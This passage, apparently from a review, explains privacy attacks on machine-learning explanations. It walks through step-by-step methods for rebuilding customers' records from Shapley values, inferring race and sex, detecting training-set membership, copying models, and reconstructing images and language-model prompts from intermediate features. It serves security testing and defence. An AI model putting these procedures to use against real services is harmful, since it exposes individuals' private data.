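*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a scoping review by Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, also identifies linear models explained with Shapley values as an especially vulnerable combination in Toma and Kikuchi's work. This is consistent with the proof of exact recovery, and it is a problem for lenders, who often choose linear models because they are easy to explain.

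## Rebuilding a record from Shapley values without any data

An attacker who has no records resembling those of the bank's customers can invent some. Luo and colleagues' second attack assumes the attacker can query the model and has obtained a customer's Shapley values, but knows nothing about how customers' incomes, ages or debts are distributed.

The second attack matches the customer's report one feature at a time. Luo and colleagues reject submitting random applications until one produces nearly the same full report, because this could take more than 10,000 queries, and a record with a similar report might still be very different from the customer's. For a credit record with 23 features, even 10,000 queries would probably be far too few. Suppose a contribution matches if it differs from the customer's by at most a fifth of its range. If contributions were independent and evenly spread,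 about 40% of random records would match on any one feature, but only about one in 1.4 billion would match on all 23.

### How the attack works

Matching features separately makes sense if the model is roughly a sum of one-feature functions, which statisticians call a generalised additive model:

f(x) ≈ f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each fᵢ can be a curve. In such a model, the contribution of feature i depends only on that feature's value, its reference value and the noise from sampling orders:

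sᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(xᵢ⁰) + noise

Two applicants with the same income would then have about the same income contribution, whatever their ages and debts. The attacker can use this without working out any of the functions:

1. Create random records, drawing each feature independently, and submit them to the service. Luo and colleagues used between 100 and 1,600.
2. Pick a feature and rank the random records by how close their contribution for it is to the customer's.
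3. Keep the 30 closest records as candidates, plus any others whose contribution is within a set tolerance. The default tolerance is a fifth of the range of the Shapley values the attacker has collected.
4. If the candidates' values for the feature span more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, give no estimate. Otherwise, estimate the customer's value as their average.
5. Repeat for the other features, using the same random records.

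This small example uses six random records, three candidates and the earlier linear model, in which the first feature's contribution is 2 × (x₁ − 0.5). The customer's contribution for that feature is 0.6, so the true value of x₁ is 0.8.

| Random value of x₁ | Its contribution | Distance from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
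| 0.35 | −0.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | −0.80 | 1.40 |

The three closest values span 0.18 and average 0.82. For a linear model, the two-query method would give exactly 0.8, so averaging loses some precision. However, the attack tolerates noise and also works on nonlinear models, provided the contribution steadily rises or falls around the customer's value.

The attack can give a wrong estimate if a feature's contribution rises and then falls as its value increases. Suppose ages range from 20 to 80, and applicants aged 35 and 55 receive the same contribution for age. With a narrow tolerance, the candidates cluster around those two ages and span about 0.33 of the range, so the attack doesn't abstain. It estimates about 45, which is wrong for both applicants. If the matching ages were 25 and 65, the candidates would span about 0.67 of the range and the attack would abstain.

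The default tolerance is wide enough that, if a feature has a linear effect and its contributions cover the whole range, the candidates can lie up to 0.2 on either side of the true value. They span at most 0.4, which only just passes the limit.

This matters most for features such as income, where real values cluster near one end of the scale. Suppose the attacker draws incomes evenly between zero and £1,000,000 and the customer earns £50,000. With 100 random records, the 30 candidates would run from about zero to £300,000, and the estimate would be about £150,000. The error is only 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, but the estimate is three times the customer's income. An attacker who guessed a more realistic range for incomes could make a much more accurate estimate.

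### The error bound

Luo and colleagues derive a limit on the error by treating the customer's value as another random draw from the same distribution as the candidates. Call its mean μ and its standard deviation σ. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, limits how far the customer's value x is likely to be from the mean:

P(|x − μ| ≤ uσ) ≥ 1 − 1/u²

For u = 2, the probability is at least 75%. The estimate x̂ is the average of k candidates, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far that average is likely to be from μ when every candidate lies between a and b:

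P(|x̂ − μ| ≤ w) ≥ 1 − 2 · exp(−2kw² / (b − a)²)

If both statements hold, x and x̂ are at most uσ + w apart. The customer's value and the candidates are independent draws under these assumptions, so the two probabilities can be multiplied:

P(|x − x̂| ≤ uσ + w) ≥ (1 − 1/u²) · (1 − 2 · exp(−2kw² / (b − a)²))

The standard deviation cannot exceed half the width of the range, (b − a)/2. Luo and colleagues give examples for widths of 0.1 and 0.5, with u = 2, w = 0.1 and k = 30. The middle row below applies the same formula to the default spread limit.

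| Width of candidate range | Largest possible σ | Limit on the error | Probability of staying within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | about 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.5 | about 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 | about 61% |

The last two rows are not very informative, because always guessing 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 gives an error of at most 0.5. The formula therefore can't show that an estimate at the default spread limit is better than a constant guess.

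Even the first row is weaker than it needs to be. The limit on σ assumes that the customer's value lies between a and b, as the candidates do. The candidates' average also lies in that range, so under the same assumption its error can't exceed the range's width. The errors are therefore certain to be at most 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5.

The assumption is also doubtful because the candidates come from records whose features the attacker drew independently, whereas a real applicant's income, age and debts tend to be correlated. The 75% is therefore not the share of real customers for whom the estimate will be close.

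### When features interact

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved that Shapley values recover a model's one-feature functions exactly if the model has no interactions between features and absent features are replaced without regard to those present. They also trained an additive model on US census data and computed its Shapley values with SHAP's standard approximation. For the feature they plotted, the values lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

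People often choose additive models because they are easy to interpret, and Bordt and von Luxburg note that they are often about as accurate as more complicated models on tabular data. A lender that uses an additive model also gives an attacker who has no data the best conditions for matching each feature separately.

If features do interact, a feature's Shapley value is its own effect plus half of each two-feature interaction it takes part in, a third of each three-feature interaction, and so on (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2022, *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*). In the earlier model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + x₁x₂, with a reference sample of (0, 0), the interaction is x₁x₂. Each feature gets half of it, so s₁ = x₁ + x₁x₂/2.

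A customer with the record (0.5, 1) has a first Shapley value of 0.75. Other records share that value:

| x₂ | x₁ that gives s₁ = 0.75 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

Suppose the attacker submits a huge number of evenly spread random records and keeps only those whose first Shapley value is almost exactly 0.75. The candidates for x₁ range from 0.50 to 0.75, well within the spread limit, and average about 0.62. More queries won't bring the estimate closer to 0.50. With the default tolerance, the candidates would range from about 0.3 to 1, so the attack would abstain.

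If most of the bank's real applicants had x₂ close to 1, the attacker with the narrow tolerance would overestimate x₁ for nearly everyone with that contribution. The attacker has no data that would reveal the mistake.

Using both Shapley values avoids the problem. The second value is 2x₂ + x₁x₂/2 = 2.25, and the two equations have two solutions, (0.5, 1) and (−6, −2.25). Only the first has both x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1.

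The attacker doesn't know these equations but can still combine the two values. The second Shapley value, 2.25, is possible only if x₂ is between 0.9 and 1. If the attacker keeps only random records with x₂ in that range, the first Shapley value, 0.75, narrows x₁ to between 0.50 and 0.52. This takes more queries, because only about a tenth of the random records have a suitable x₂. With 23 features, the attacker would also have to find out which ones interact.

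Interactions can also cancel a feature's own effect. Hiabu and colleagues give the example f = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where both features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.3. In their version of the Shapley value, absent features take values from across the dataset instead of from one reference sample. For a person with the record (1, −0.7), the first feature's own effect is 0.4 and its share of the interaction is −0.4, so its Shapley value is 0. An attacker who assumed that a Shapley value of 0 meant an average feature value would be off by one standard deviation.

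The inverse network in the first attack can learn such combinations, but Luo and colleagues say an attacker without data cannot train one, because the distribution of customers' features is unknown. However, Yang and colleagues' attack with invented records had some success on intermediate features. A tester should therefore also train an inverse network on the random records and their Shapley values, and compare the two attacks.

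### How often the attack gives an estimate

Luo and colleagues report that, with 100 queries, the attack had an average error of about 0.14 on the features it estimated. The table shows the share of features the attack estimated on Google Cloud with 100 queries and with 1,600.

| Dataset | Neural network | Support vector machine | Random forest | Gradient-boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 59% → 80% | 56% → 96% | 45% → 59% | 47% → 75% |
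| Diabetes | 39% → 83% | 38% → 70% | 28% → 45% | 32% → 54% |
| IDA | 78% → 99.7% | 90% → 96% | 31% → 49% | 29% → 38% |
| Insurance | 95% → 97% | 61% → 75% | 32% → 45% | 30% → 34% |

The share of features the attack could estimate depended heavily on the type of model. With 100 queries on Insurance, it was 95% for the neural network and 32% for the random forest. Luo and colleagues attribute this difference, as they do for the first attack, to the more complicated boundaries of tree-based models.

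Interactions may be another reason. Bordt and von Luxburg found that a random forest predicting income relied on interactions among many features at once. Their finding is consistent with the pattern in the table but doesn't establish the cause, because they used different data and did not measure neural networks.

Going from 100 queries to 200 sometimes helped a lot. For the neural network on Diabetes, the success rate rose from 39% to 67%. One likely reason is that the attack must keep at least 30 candidates. That is nearly a third of 100 random records, including some with quite different contributions, so the attack can be more selective when it has 200. An attacker limited to 100 queries could lower the minimum, but averaging over fewer candidates would remove less noise.

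Increasing the number of queries improved accuracy less. For the neural network on Credit, going from 100 to 1,600 queries reduced the average error by 0.05. The attack keeps every record that falls within the tolerance, so extra queries add candidates without necessarily narrowing their spread.

Success rates were usually lower on Microsoft's and IBM's tools than on Google's. For the neural network on Credit, they were 69% on Microsoft's, 64% on IBM's and 80% on Google's. Luo and colleagues suggest that the regression method used by Microsoft and IBM may produce errors larger than the attack's tolerance. But for the neural network on Diabetes, the success rate was higher on Microsoft's tool (99.99%) than on Google's (83%).

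The published rates are not entirely consistent. For gradient-boosted trees on Credit using Google Cloud, the rate is 45% with 1,000 queries in the comparison of platforms, but 70% with 800 queries and 75% with 1,600 in the comparison of query numbers. Small differences between the other rates may therefore not be meaningful.

A low success rate also doesn't show that the remaining features are safe. Suppose a tree-based model uses a yes-or-no feature, such as whether the applicant owns a home, coded as 1 or 0. The trees split it at 0.5, and it doesn't interact with other features. If the attacker draws random values between 0 and 1, every value above 0.5 gives the same contribution as a "yes". When the true answer is "yes", the matching values span about half the scale, so the attack abstains. An attacker who submitted only 0s and 1s would find that all the matching records had a 1 and get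 the answer right.

### Less noise barely helped

Sampling noise hindered the second attack only slightly, much as it had the first. In the same experiment with gradient-boosted trees, Luo and colleagues gave it 1,000 queries at each of four levels of sampling error. One level used exact Shapley values. At the others, the error stayed within a set limit with 90% probability, and their formula gives the number of random orders needed to meet that limit.

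| Sampling error, as a share of the range | Random orders needed | Second attack's success rate, Credit | Second attack's success rate, Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | about 37 | 46.9% | 47.3% |
| 1/10 | about 150 | 46.9% | 49.2% |
| 1/20 | about 600 | 47.6% | 49.6% |
| None | all of them | 48.2% | 50.6% |

Removing the noise entirely raised the success rate by only one to three percentage points, and the average error also fell only slightly.

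The experiment is weaker evidence of what an attacker could do with exact values. Luo and colleagues kept the tolerance at a fifth of the range throughout, because they assumed the attacker didn't know how noisy the values were. Even with no noise, the second attack therefore kept candidates whose contributions were quite far from the customer's. An attacker who knew the service returned exact values could use a much narrower tolerance. Services can often calculate exact values for tree-based models, so a bank that uses these models should also test the attack with a narrower tolerance. Narrowing it could help the attacker where contributions change in small steps, but might not help much where many feature values produce the same contribution.

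### Comparing the two attacks

In the noise experiment, the second attack had a slightly lower average error than the first. Luo and colleagues explain that this is because it made no estimate for about half the features, mostly the less important ones.

An attack can therefore have a lower average error while doing worse on the features it estimates. Suppose the first attack has an error of 0.08 on the easier half of the features and 0.16 on the harder half, for an average of 0.12. If the second attack has an error of 0.11 on the easier half and abstains on the rest, its reported average is 0.11. A fair comparison would use only the features that both attacks estimated, where the errors are 0.08 and 0.11.

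Abstaining is still useful to an attacker, who can ignore the least certain estimates. Discussing membership inference, Oksuz and colleagues ask researchers whose attacks select their targets to report how many records the attack covers, how it selects them, and whether a real attacker would have the information needed to select them. Here the attacker has that information, because the spread of the candidates can be computed from the attacker's own queries and the customer's report alone.

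A tester should fill in this attack's missing estimates with 0.5 instead of the median, because an attacker without data doesn't know the median. In the example, if the harder features have evenly spread values, this would raise the second attack's average error from 0.11 to 0.18. Luo and colleagues did not compare the attack with always answering 0.5.

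## What other kinds of explanation reveal

A bank worried that Shapley values might reveal private data could switch to another kind of explanation, but whether that helps depends partly on whose data the bank wants to protect. Some explanations expose the record they explain, such as a customer's loan application. Others expose training records, which may belong to people who never asked for an explanation.

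### Who showed what first

Researchers attacked several other kinds of explanation before they turned to Shapley values. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick used explanations to work out which records were in a model's training data, and sometimes to recover those records. The paper first circulated in 2019, and *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists the conference version under July 2021.

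In *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) cite the 2019 version but instead attacked the record being explained. They rebuilt photographs from maps of the areas that influenced a model's output.

Two more attacks on explained records followed in 2022. In *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, Duddu and Boutet (2022) inferred people's race and sex from feature contributions. Luo and colleagues reconstructed records from Shapley values, in what they describe as the first study of the privacy risks of Shapley values. GradientSHAP, one of the four methods that Duddu and Boutet attacked, also estimates Shapley values, but only Luo and colleagues tried to recover all the input features.

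| Study | Explanation | What the attacker learns | Whose record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shokri and colleagues | Gradients | Whether a record was in the training data | Training record |
| Shokri and colleagues | Influential training examples | The examples themselves | Training record |
| Zhao and colleagues | Saliency maps | The photograph | Explained record |
| Duddu and Boutet | Feature contributions | Race and sex | Explained record |
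| Luo and colleagues | Shapley values | Input features | Explained record |

### Photographs from saliency maps

A saliency map scores each part of an image by how much it mattered to a model's output. In Zhao and colleagues' main example, a model classifies the emotion on a face, and an attacker obtains the model's scores for six emotions and the saliency map for one person's photograph. The attacker also has other photographs and can query the model, so they can train an inverse network much as they would with intermediate features.

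The design of that network affects how well it reconstructs the input. Zhao and colleagues first gave it the map as a plain list of numbers, which worked better than using the scores alone but discarded each number's position in the picture. Their better designs included a U-Net, a type of network that carries this layout over to the matching parts of the reconstruction. A tester who tries only the simplest inverse network could therefore underestimate the leak.

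The kind of map matters too. The table lists four kinds from least to most revealing.

| Kind of map | What its values show |
|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | Each pixel's share of the output, traced back through the network |
| Gradient | How much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly |
| Grad-CAM | How strongly the last convolutional layer responded in each area, weighted by its effect on the output |
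| Gradient × input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's own value |

The last kind leaks most because it multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. If a pixel has a value of 0.8 and a gradient of 0.5, the map shows 0.4. Anyone who also has the gradient map can divide 0.4 by 0.5 and recover the pixel's value exactly. A service that offered both maps would reveal every pixel of the photograph whose gradient was not zero.

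Grad-CAM maps are much coarser. In the emotion model, each map had 256 values for a photograph of 16,384 pixels. But a Grad-CAM map is a weighted sum of many intermediate feature maps, which developers may want to inspect one by one. Those separate maps gave better reconstructions than the combined map.

To test whether the reconstructed faces were recognisable, Zhao and colleagues trained a separate program to identify people from the original photographs and ran it on the reconstructions. With a saliency map added to the emotion scores, the program identified people correctly up to 33 times as often. Releasing the separate Grad-CAM maps raised this to 42 times.

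These multiples are so large because emotion scores contain very little information about who someone is. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a 42-fold rise must start below 2.4%. If the scores alone did no better than guessing among the 115 people in the dataset, a 33-fold rise would mean an accuracy of about 29%. Zhao and colleagues also tested a model that recognises celebrities. Its scores already reveal a good deal about identity, and the explanation raised accuracy by a factor of 2.4 at most.

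For models that provide no explanations, Zhao and colleagues computed saliency maps from an imitation of the model and trained another network to predict those maps from the real model's scores. With the predicted maps, the program identified people up to 2.15 times as often as with the scores alone. A map predicted from the scores can't contain anything about the photograph that the scores lacked, so the gain must come from using the scores better. To measure what a real explanation adds, a tester should therefore let the scores-only attacker use this method too.

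Zhao and colleagues chose small networks so that the Grad-CAM maps would not be too small. A deeper network may produce a coarser map that reveals less. The attacker's data also matter. Training on faces from a different collection still helped, but less.

### Race and sex from feature contributions

An attacker may want only one fact about the explained record, such as the person's race or sex. Duddu and Boutet tested this kind of attack on census records and on data about criminal defendants in Florida, law students and credit card customers. Their attacker has similar records that include race and sex, gets explanations for them from the target model, and trains a classifier to predict race or sex from the explanation.

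They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives that the attacker finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows their results averaged over the four datasets. The results for explanations are also averaged over the four explanation methods. The results for scores come from an earlier attack by Aalmoes and colleagues that used the same experimental set-up.

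| What the model received | What the attacker used | F1, race | F1, sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex among its inputs | Explanations | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Race and sex among its inputs | Scores only | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Neither race nor sex | Explanations | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Neither race nor sex | Scores only | 0.83 | 0.79 |

When race and sex were inputs, the explanation included a contribution for each. An attribute's contribution was often enough on its own to infer that attribute. For example, the contribution for sex tends to differ between men and women.

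When the model received neither, the attacker had to rely on proxies, inputs that tend to go with the missing attribute. The census data, for instance, include a person's relationship to others in the household, with "husband" and "wife" among the options. If a model gives husbands and wives different contributions, an attacker who can tell the contributions apart learns the applicant's sex, even though the model never received it. Other proxies, such as occupation and working hours, are weaker alone but can be informative together.

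In this second case, however, the explanations seem to have added little or nothing, since the scores alone did about as well. Duddu and Boutet conclude that explanations reveal more than scores in both cases, and Oksuz and colleagues summarise the study that way. The averages support this conclusion only for models that received race and sex. The clearest exception is sex in the census data, where explanations reached 0.82 to 0.85 and the scores alone reached 0.80.

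The F1 score also makes a constant guess look good. If a share p of people have the more common value, someone who gives that answer for everyone has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so:

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Giving the positive answer for everyone scores 0.67 even when an attribute is evenly split. In the census data, 86% of people are white, according to Shokri and colleagues, so if "white" is the positive answer, giving it for everyone scores 0.92. Duddu and Boutet's attack scored between 0.92 and 0.94 for race on that dataset when race was not an input to the model, so the attack may have revealed almost nothing about individuals.

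Duddu and Boutet also argue that the model must have memorised private information, because race and sex are almost uncorrelated with the other features. But most of the correlations they report are averages over many features, which could easily hide one strong proxy. Race is also related to income in the census data, where Shokri and colleagues' figures show that 12% of Black people are in the high-income group, compared with 25% of everyone. Proxies are therefore a more likely explanation than memorisation.

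A bank that leaves sex out of its model should still check whether its reports reveal it.

### Shapley values, DeepLIFT and LIME compared

Luo and colleagues compared three explanation formats by running their first attack against each. This attack trains an inverse network on similar records. They used the Adult census data and a neural network on Google Cloud.

| What the attacker used | Average error |
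|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.077 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.153 |
| LIME | 0.188 |
| Random draws, without an explanation | 0.193 |

DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, then traces the differences back to the input features. LIME makes many altered copies of a record, runs them through the model and fits a simple model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. If the simple model is linear, its coefficients are the explanation.

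Only the attack on Shapley values clearly beat the earlier estimate of about 0.14 for always guessing the median. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to how the methods work. The same formula turns every record into Shapley values, so an inverse network can learn to reverse it. DeepLIFT and LIME approximate the model separately around each record, and the relationship between records and explanations is less stable, so training the inverse network made little progress.

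Luo and colleagues say that an attacker would need to adapt the method for DeepLIFT and LIME, but they do not conclude that either is safe. An inverse network that ignored LIME and always returned the median would probably have done better than 0.188, so that result may be due to poor training as much as to any protection from LIME.

In their 2024 technical report *Evaluation of Feature Inference Risk from Explainable AI metrics*, Toma and Kikuchi also found LIME vulnerable. They attacked five types of model on the Adult, Bank and Credit datasets, giving the attacker between 100 and 1,600 known records. The attack on LIME beat random draws for every type of model. As in the other study, Shapley values leaked more than LIME, and this held however many records the attacker had.

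They disagree on whether LIME leaks at all, perhaps because Luo and colleagues tested it on only one dataset and one type of model. The way the software represents a record may also matter. If LIME fits its simple model to the raw feature values, then for the earlier linear model with weights of 2 and −3, the coefficients are 2 and −3 for every customer. They reveal the bank's model but nothing about the customer, whereas Shapley values for the same model reveal the whole record.

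LIME can treat categorical features differently. In a worked example by Toma and Kikuchi, its simple model receives only a 1 if an altered copy has the same category as the original record, or a 0 if it doesn't, so the coefficient measures the effect of the customer's own category compared with the others. The example's customer is in category A, which lowers the output, and the coefficient is −0.30. A customer in category B, which raises the output, would normally have a positive coefficient, so the sign alone helps an attacker distinguish the two categories.

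Toma and Kikuchi compared the attack only with random draws from the attacker's own records, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the attack's accuracy came from LIME.

DeepLIFT looked fairly safe in Luo and colleagues' test, which averaged the error over all features. But when sex was one of the model's inputs, Duddu and Boutet's classifier predicted it from DeepLIFT explanations of the census data with an F1 score of 0.96. Even if two-thirds of the people were men, always guessing "male" would score only 0.80. A bank considering DeepLIFT or LIME should therefore train a separate attack for each sensitive feature, as well as one that reconstructs the whole record.

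### Membership inference from gradients

Membership in the training data can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, for example, learning that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

Shokri and colleagues submit the record and look at the gradient explanation, which has one number gᵢ for each input feature. They measure how widely these numbers vary around their mean ḡ:

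V = Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)²

If V is below a chosen threshold, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data. For example, a record with gradients of 0.1 and −0.1 has V = 0.02, while one with gradients of 0.9 and −0.7 has V = 1.28. With a threshold of 0.5, the attacker would guess that only the first was in the training data.

The method works because training tends to push the model's decision boundary, where its answer changes, away from the training records. Small changes to a training record then barely affect the output, so the gradients at that record are small. Other records are more likely to lie near the boundary, where the output changes steeply.

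The attacker chooses the threshold by training models on similar data and finding the value that best separates those models' training records from other records. Three such models gave results close to those of the best possible threshold.

The attack worked on shopping records with 600 features and hospital stays with 6,170. It did not work on two image datasets, where gradients varied too much between images. It did no better than guessing on the Adult data and records of diabetes patients.

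One likely reason is that the models for those last two datasets were almost as accurate on new records as on training records, so there was little difference for an attacker to detect. The Adult model was right 85% of the time on both kinds of record, whereas the model for hospital stays was right 98% of the time on training records and 52% of the time on new ones.

The number of features may also matter. On artificial data, Shokri and colleagues found almost no relationship between gradient size and membership with up to about 100 features, but found one with 1,000 to 10,000. A loan model that has 23 features and works as well on new applicants as on its training data is therefore a poor target for this attack.

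An attack that combined gradients with the model's scores did only as well as one that used the stronger of the two alone. The explanation matters most when a service returns it with a decision but no scores.

Shokri and colleagues found that two other methods, LIME and SmoothGrad, gave an attacker no advantage over guessing. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many slightly altered copies of a record. The evidence on LIME is limited. Because LIME is slow to compute, the researchers tested it on small models trained on 1,000 records from two datasets. The gradient attack also failed on one of these datasets, the shopping records, so the LIME result there is weak evidence that LIME is safe.

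They suggest that both methods leak less because they rely on altered records, which are unlike the training data and on which the model may behave arbitrarily. If so, the altered records that improve privacy may also prevent the explanation from describing how the model treats real people.

### Using explanations to guide membership inference

Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Liu and colleagues that uses the explanation to choose what to query next. The attacker ranks an image's pixels by their importance in the explanation, alters the most or least important areas, and records how the model's confidence falls. A classifier then predicts from that pattern whether the image was in the training data.

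This approach worked with seven explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad. The attacker uses the explanation only to choose which areas to alter, so explanations don't have to look different for training images.

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, the attack had an AUC between 0.915 and 0.931. AUC is the probability that an attack ranks a randomly chosen training record above a randomly chosen record from outside the training set, so guessing would score 0.5. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack correctly identified between 2.2% and 3.7% of the training images.

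If only 100 of 10,000 candidates were training images, the attacker would correctly flag two to four and wrongly flag about 10.

The version without explanations divided each image into segments and altered them. It also did well, so an operator who withheld explanations but allowed repeated queries would still face much of the risk.

Defences that change only the scores leave another gap. MemGuard, published in 2019, slightly changes a model's scores to mislead a classifier used to detect training records. If the service also returned unaltered gradients, Shokri and colleagues' threshold would still work, because it doesn't use the scores. Liu and colleagues' attack does use them, so a tester should run it with MemGuard switched on to check whether the defence stops it.

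The name of an explanation method is also a poor guide to its risk, as DeepLeak, a study of 15 methods, found.

### Explanations that show training records

Some explanations disclose training records directly. Koh and Liang proposed a method that explains a prediction by listing the training records that influenced it most. It measures a record's influence by comparing the model's error on the prediction with and without that record in the training data.

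An attacker who holds someone's record can submit it and check whether the explanation includes that record. If it does, the record was certainly in the training data. Shokri and colleagues tested this on three datasets, using logistic regression and about 2,000 training records for each.

| Dataset | Training records that appear when the service lists one | When it lists five |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 10% | 21% |
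| Pictures of dogs and fish | 16% | 24% |
| Diabetes patients | 33% | 63% |

Unusual records were often more exposed, because a model has few similar records to learn from. In the diabetes data, the records of all children under 10 appeared when the service listed five records, although these children made up 0.2% of the data, or about four in each training set. In the Adult data, 40% of the records of Asian and Pacific Islander people appeared, compared with 21% of records overall.

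Not all small groups were at greater risk. Only about 1% of the people under 20 in the Adult data appeared in explanations. Almost no one in that age group had a high income, so the model could predict their outcomes from age without relying much on any individual.

An attacker who has no records to check can still recover some training records. Every query returns at least one, but random queries soon keep returning the same few influential ones. In Shokri and colleagues' attack, the attacker therefore works out how each recovered record's influence varies across queries, then queries only where the recovered records have no influence, so each new query must return a different record.

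Each recovered record removes one dimension from the space of possible queries, so the attack works best when records have many features. It recovered 1,790 of 1,800 training records (99.4%) for the dog and fish pictures, which have 2,048 features each. It recovered only 4.6% for Adult, which has 104 features, and 4.0% for the diabetes patients, with 127.

For datasets with fewer features, the attacker can instead submit each recovered record as the next query and may get new records back. Shokri and colleagues report that this method recovered significant parts of the training data.

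Google's example-based explanations, described earlier, could also confirm that a record is in the collection of examples. A record is more similar to itself than to anything else, so submitting one that is in the collection should return it. A bank can avoid this kind of leak simply by not showing one customer's record to another.

### Counterfactuals and copied models

A counterfactual explanation gives a similar record that would have received a different decision, such as the same loan application with an income £3,000 higher. Anyone who obtains the whole alternative record learns most of the original too, because a counterfactual usually changes only a few features. Counterfactuals can also reveal who was in the training data, which is called membership inference, since training records tend to lie further from the decision boundary and so need larger changes. According to Oksuz and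 colleagues, Pawelczyk and colleagues used this distance to find 5.13% of the training records in a home-loan dataset at a false-positive rate of 1%, but several of their tests on the Adult and Diabetes data were close to guessing. Ezzeddine and colleagues studied brain recordings and found that adding counterfactuals raised the accuracy of membership inference from 58% to 77%.

Explanations also help attackers copy models. Besides the attacks by Milli and Aïvodji described earlier, Oksuz and colleagues report that Khouna and colleagues recovered decision trees exactly from counterfactuals. Miura and colleagues used gradients to copy an image classifier, reaching 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries, compared with 20 million for a similar method without explanations. Even 2.5 million queries would be hard to send unnoticed, but simpler models can take far fewer. One attack closely imitated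 a logistic regression model for breast cancer with 100 queries. A copy doesn't disclose anyone's record by itself, but an attacker can query it without limit on their own computer and see its parameters, which makes the equation-solving attack on a customer's score possible.

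## Reducing what intermediate features reveal

A company that has to send out intermediate features can run more of the model first, send fewer features, add noise, or train the model's layers to keep less of the input. Each option reduces accuracy or requires more computation, and several have looked much safer in tests than they were.

### Retraining the attack for each defence

Suppose the financial technology company in the earlier example reverses the sign of every intermediate feature, and the agency adjusts its top model to match. The new features contain the same information as the old ones, so the agency could collect new pairs, retrain its inverse model and reconstruct the inputs as well as before. A tester who used an inverse model trained on the old features would get nonsense and wrongly conclude that the defence works.

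A fair test therefore requires training a new inverse model on the defended features. *DiffusedSplitFed* (2026), which proposes a defence for medical images, trains separate inverse models on the defended and undefended features. It tests only features saved in the first round of training, so it doesn't show what an attacker could do by combining features from many rounds.

### Splitting the model deeper

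Running more layers on the device increases its workload, and how much protection this adds depends on the attack. In *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reconstructed small photographs of faces from features taken at three depths of ResNet-18, an image classifier. Their attacker knows the model's parameters and searches the faces an image generator can produce for one whose features match the released ones. The table compares their results with those of the 2019 search by He and colleagues, using peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels.

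| Split point | 2019 search | Qiu and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24.1 | 33.1 |
| Second | 21.3 | 27.4 |
| Third | 14.1 | 21.8 |

The newer attack did slightly better at the third split than the older one did at the second. A company that had chosen the third split based on the older attack's results would have overestimated how safe that split was.

Taking features from a deeper layer protects inputs less in some models than in others. Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026), in *Position Matters*, attacked two image models with the same architecture. Reconstructions got worse with depth for the model trained to classify images, but stayed almost equally good at every depth for the one first trained to fill in missing parts of images.

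Companies often build on large public image models without changing them, so an attacker can obtain the parameters. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) used this access to reconstruct images from the deep-layer features of two such models, CLIP and DINOv2, but tested only 30 images.

Prompts can also be reconstructed from the intermediate features of language models. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens (words or parts of words) from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, with an F1 score of 0.87 for matching tokens. Their attack, which requires the model's parameters, searches for the numbers that the model assigned to each token at its input, then looks up the tokens whose numbers are closest. A second attack, which trains an inverse model instead, scored 0.82 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens.

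Dong and colleagues also tried four defences: rounding the internal numbers, dropping some of them, and adding noise in two ways. Each defence either failed to stop the attack that works without the model's parameters or made the language model perform much worse.

### Sending fewer numbers

Some systems save bandwidth by sending only the largest intermediate features and treating the rest as zero. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, August 2026) tested whether sending less also reveals less.

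A message of this kind contains the values of the kept features and their positions in the full list. Hoefler and colleagues kept the largest 5% of features from a ResNet-18 and trained one inverse model on the values and another on the positions. The table shows the results on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. Similarity is the structural similarity (SSIM) between the original and the reconstruction.

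| What the server receives | Model's accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 53.1% | 0.559 |
| Largest 5%, values and positions | 52.2% | 0.435 |
| Positions only | 49.8% | 0.428 |
| Values only, at random positions | 16.2% | 0.145 |
| Random positions, no values | 15.5% | 0.142 |

The positions alone revealed almost as much as the whole message, but the values revealed almost nothing without them. Each position corresponds to a particular pattern in a particular part of the image, so a list of the strongest features roughly shows what is in the image and where.

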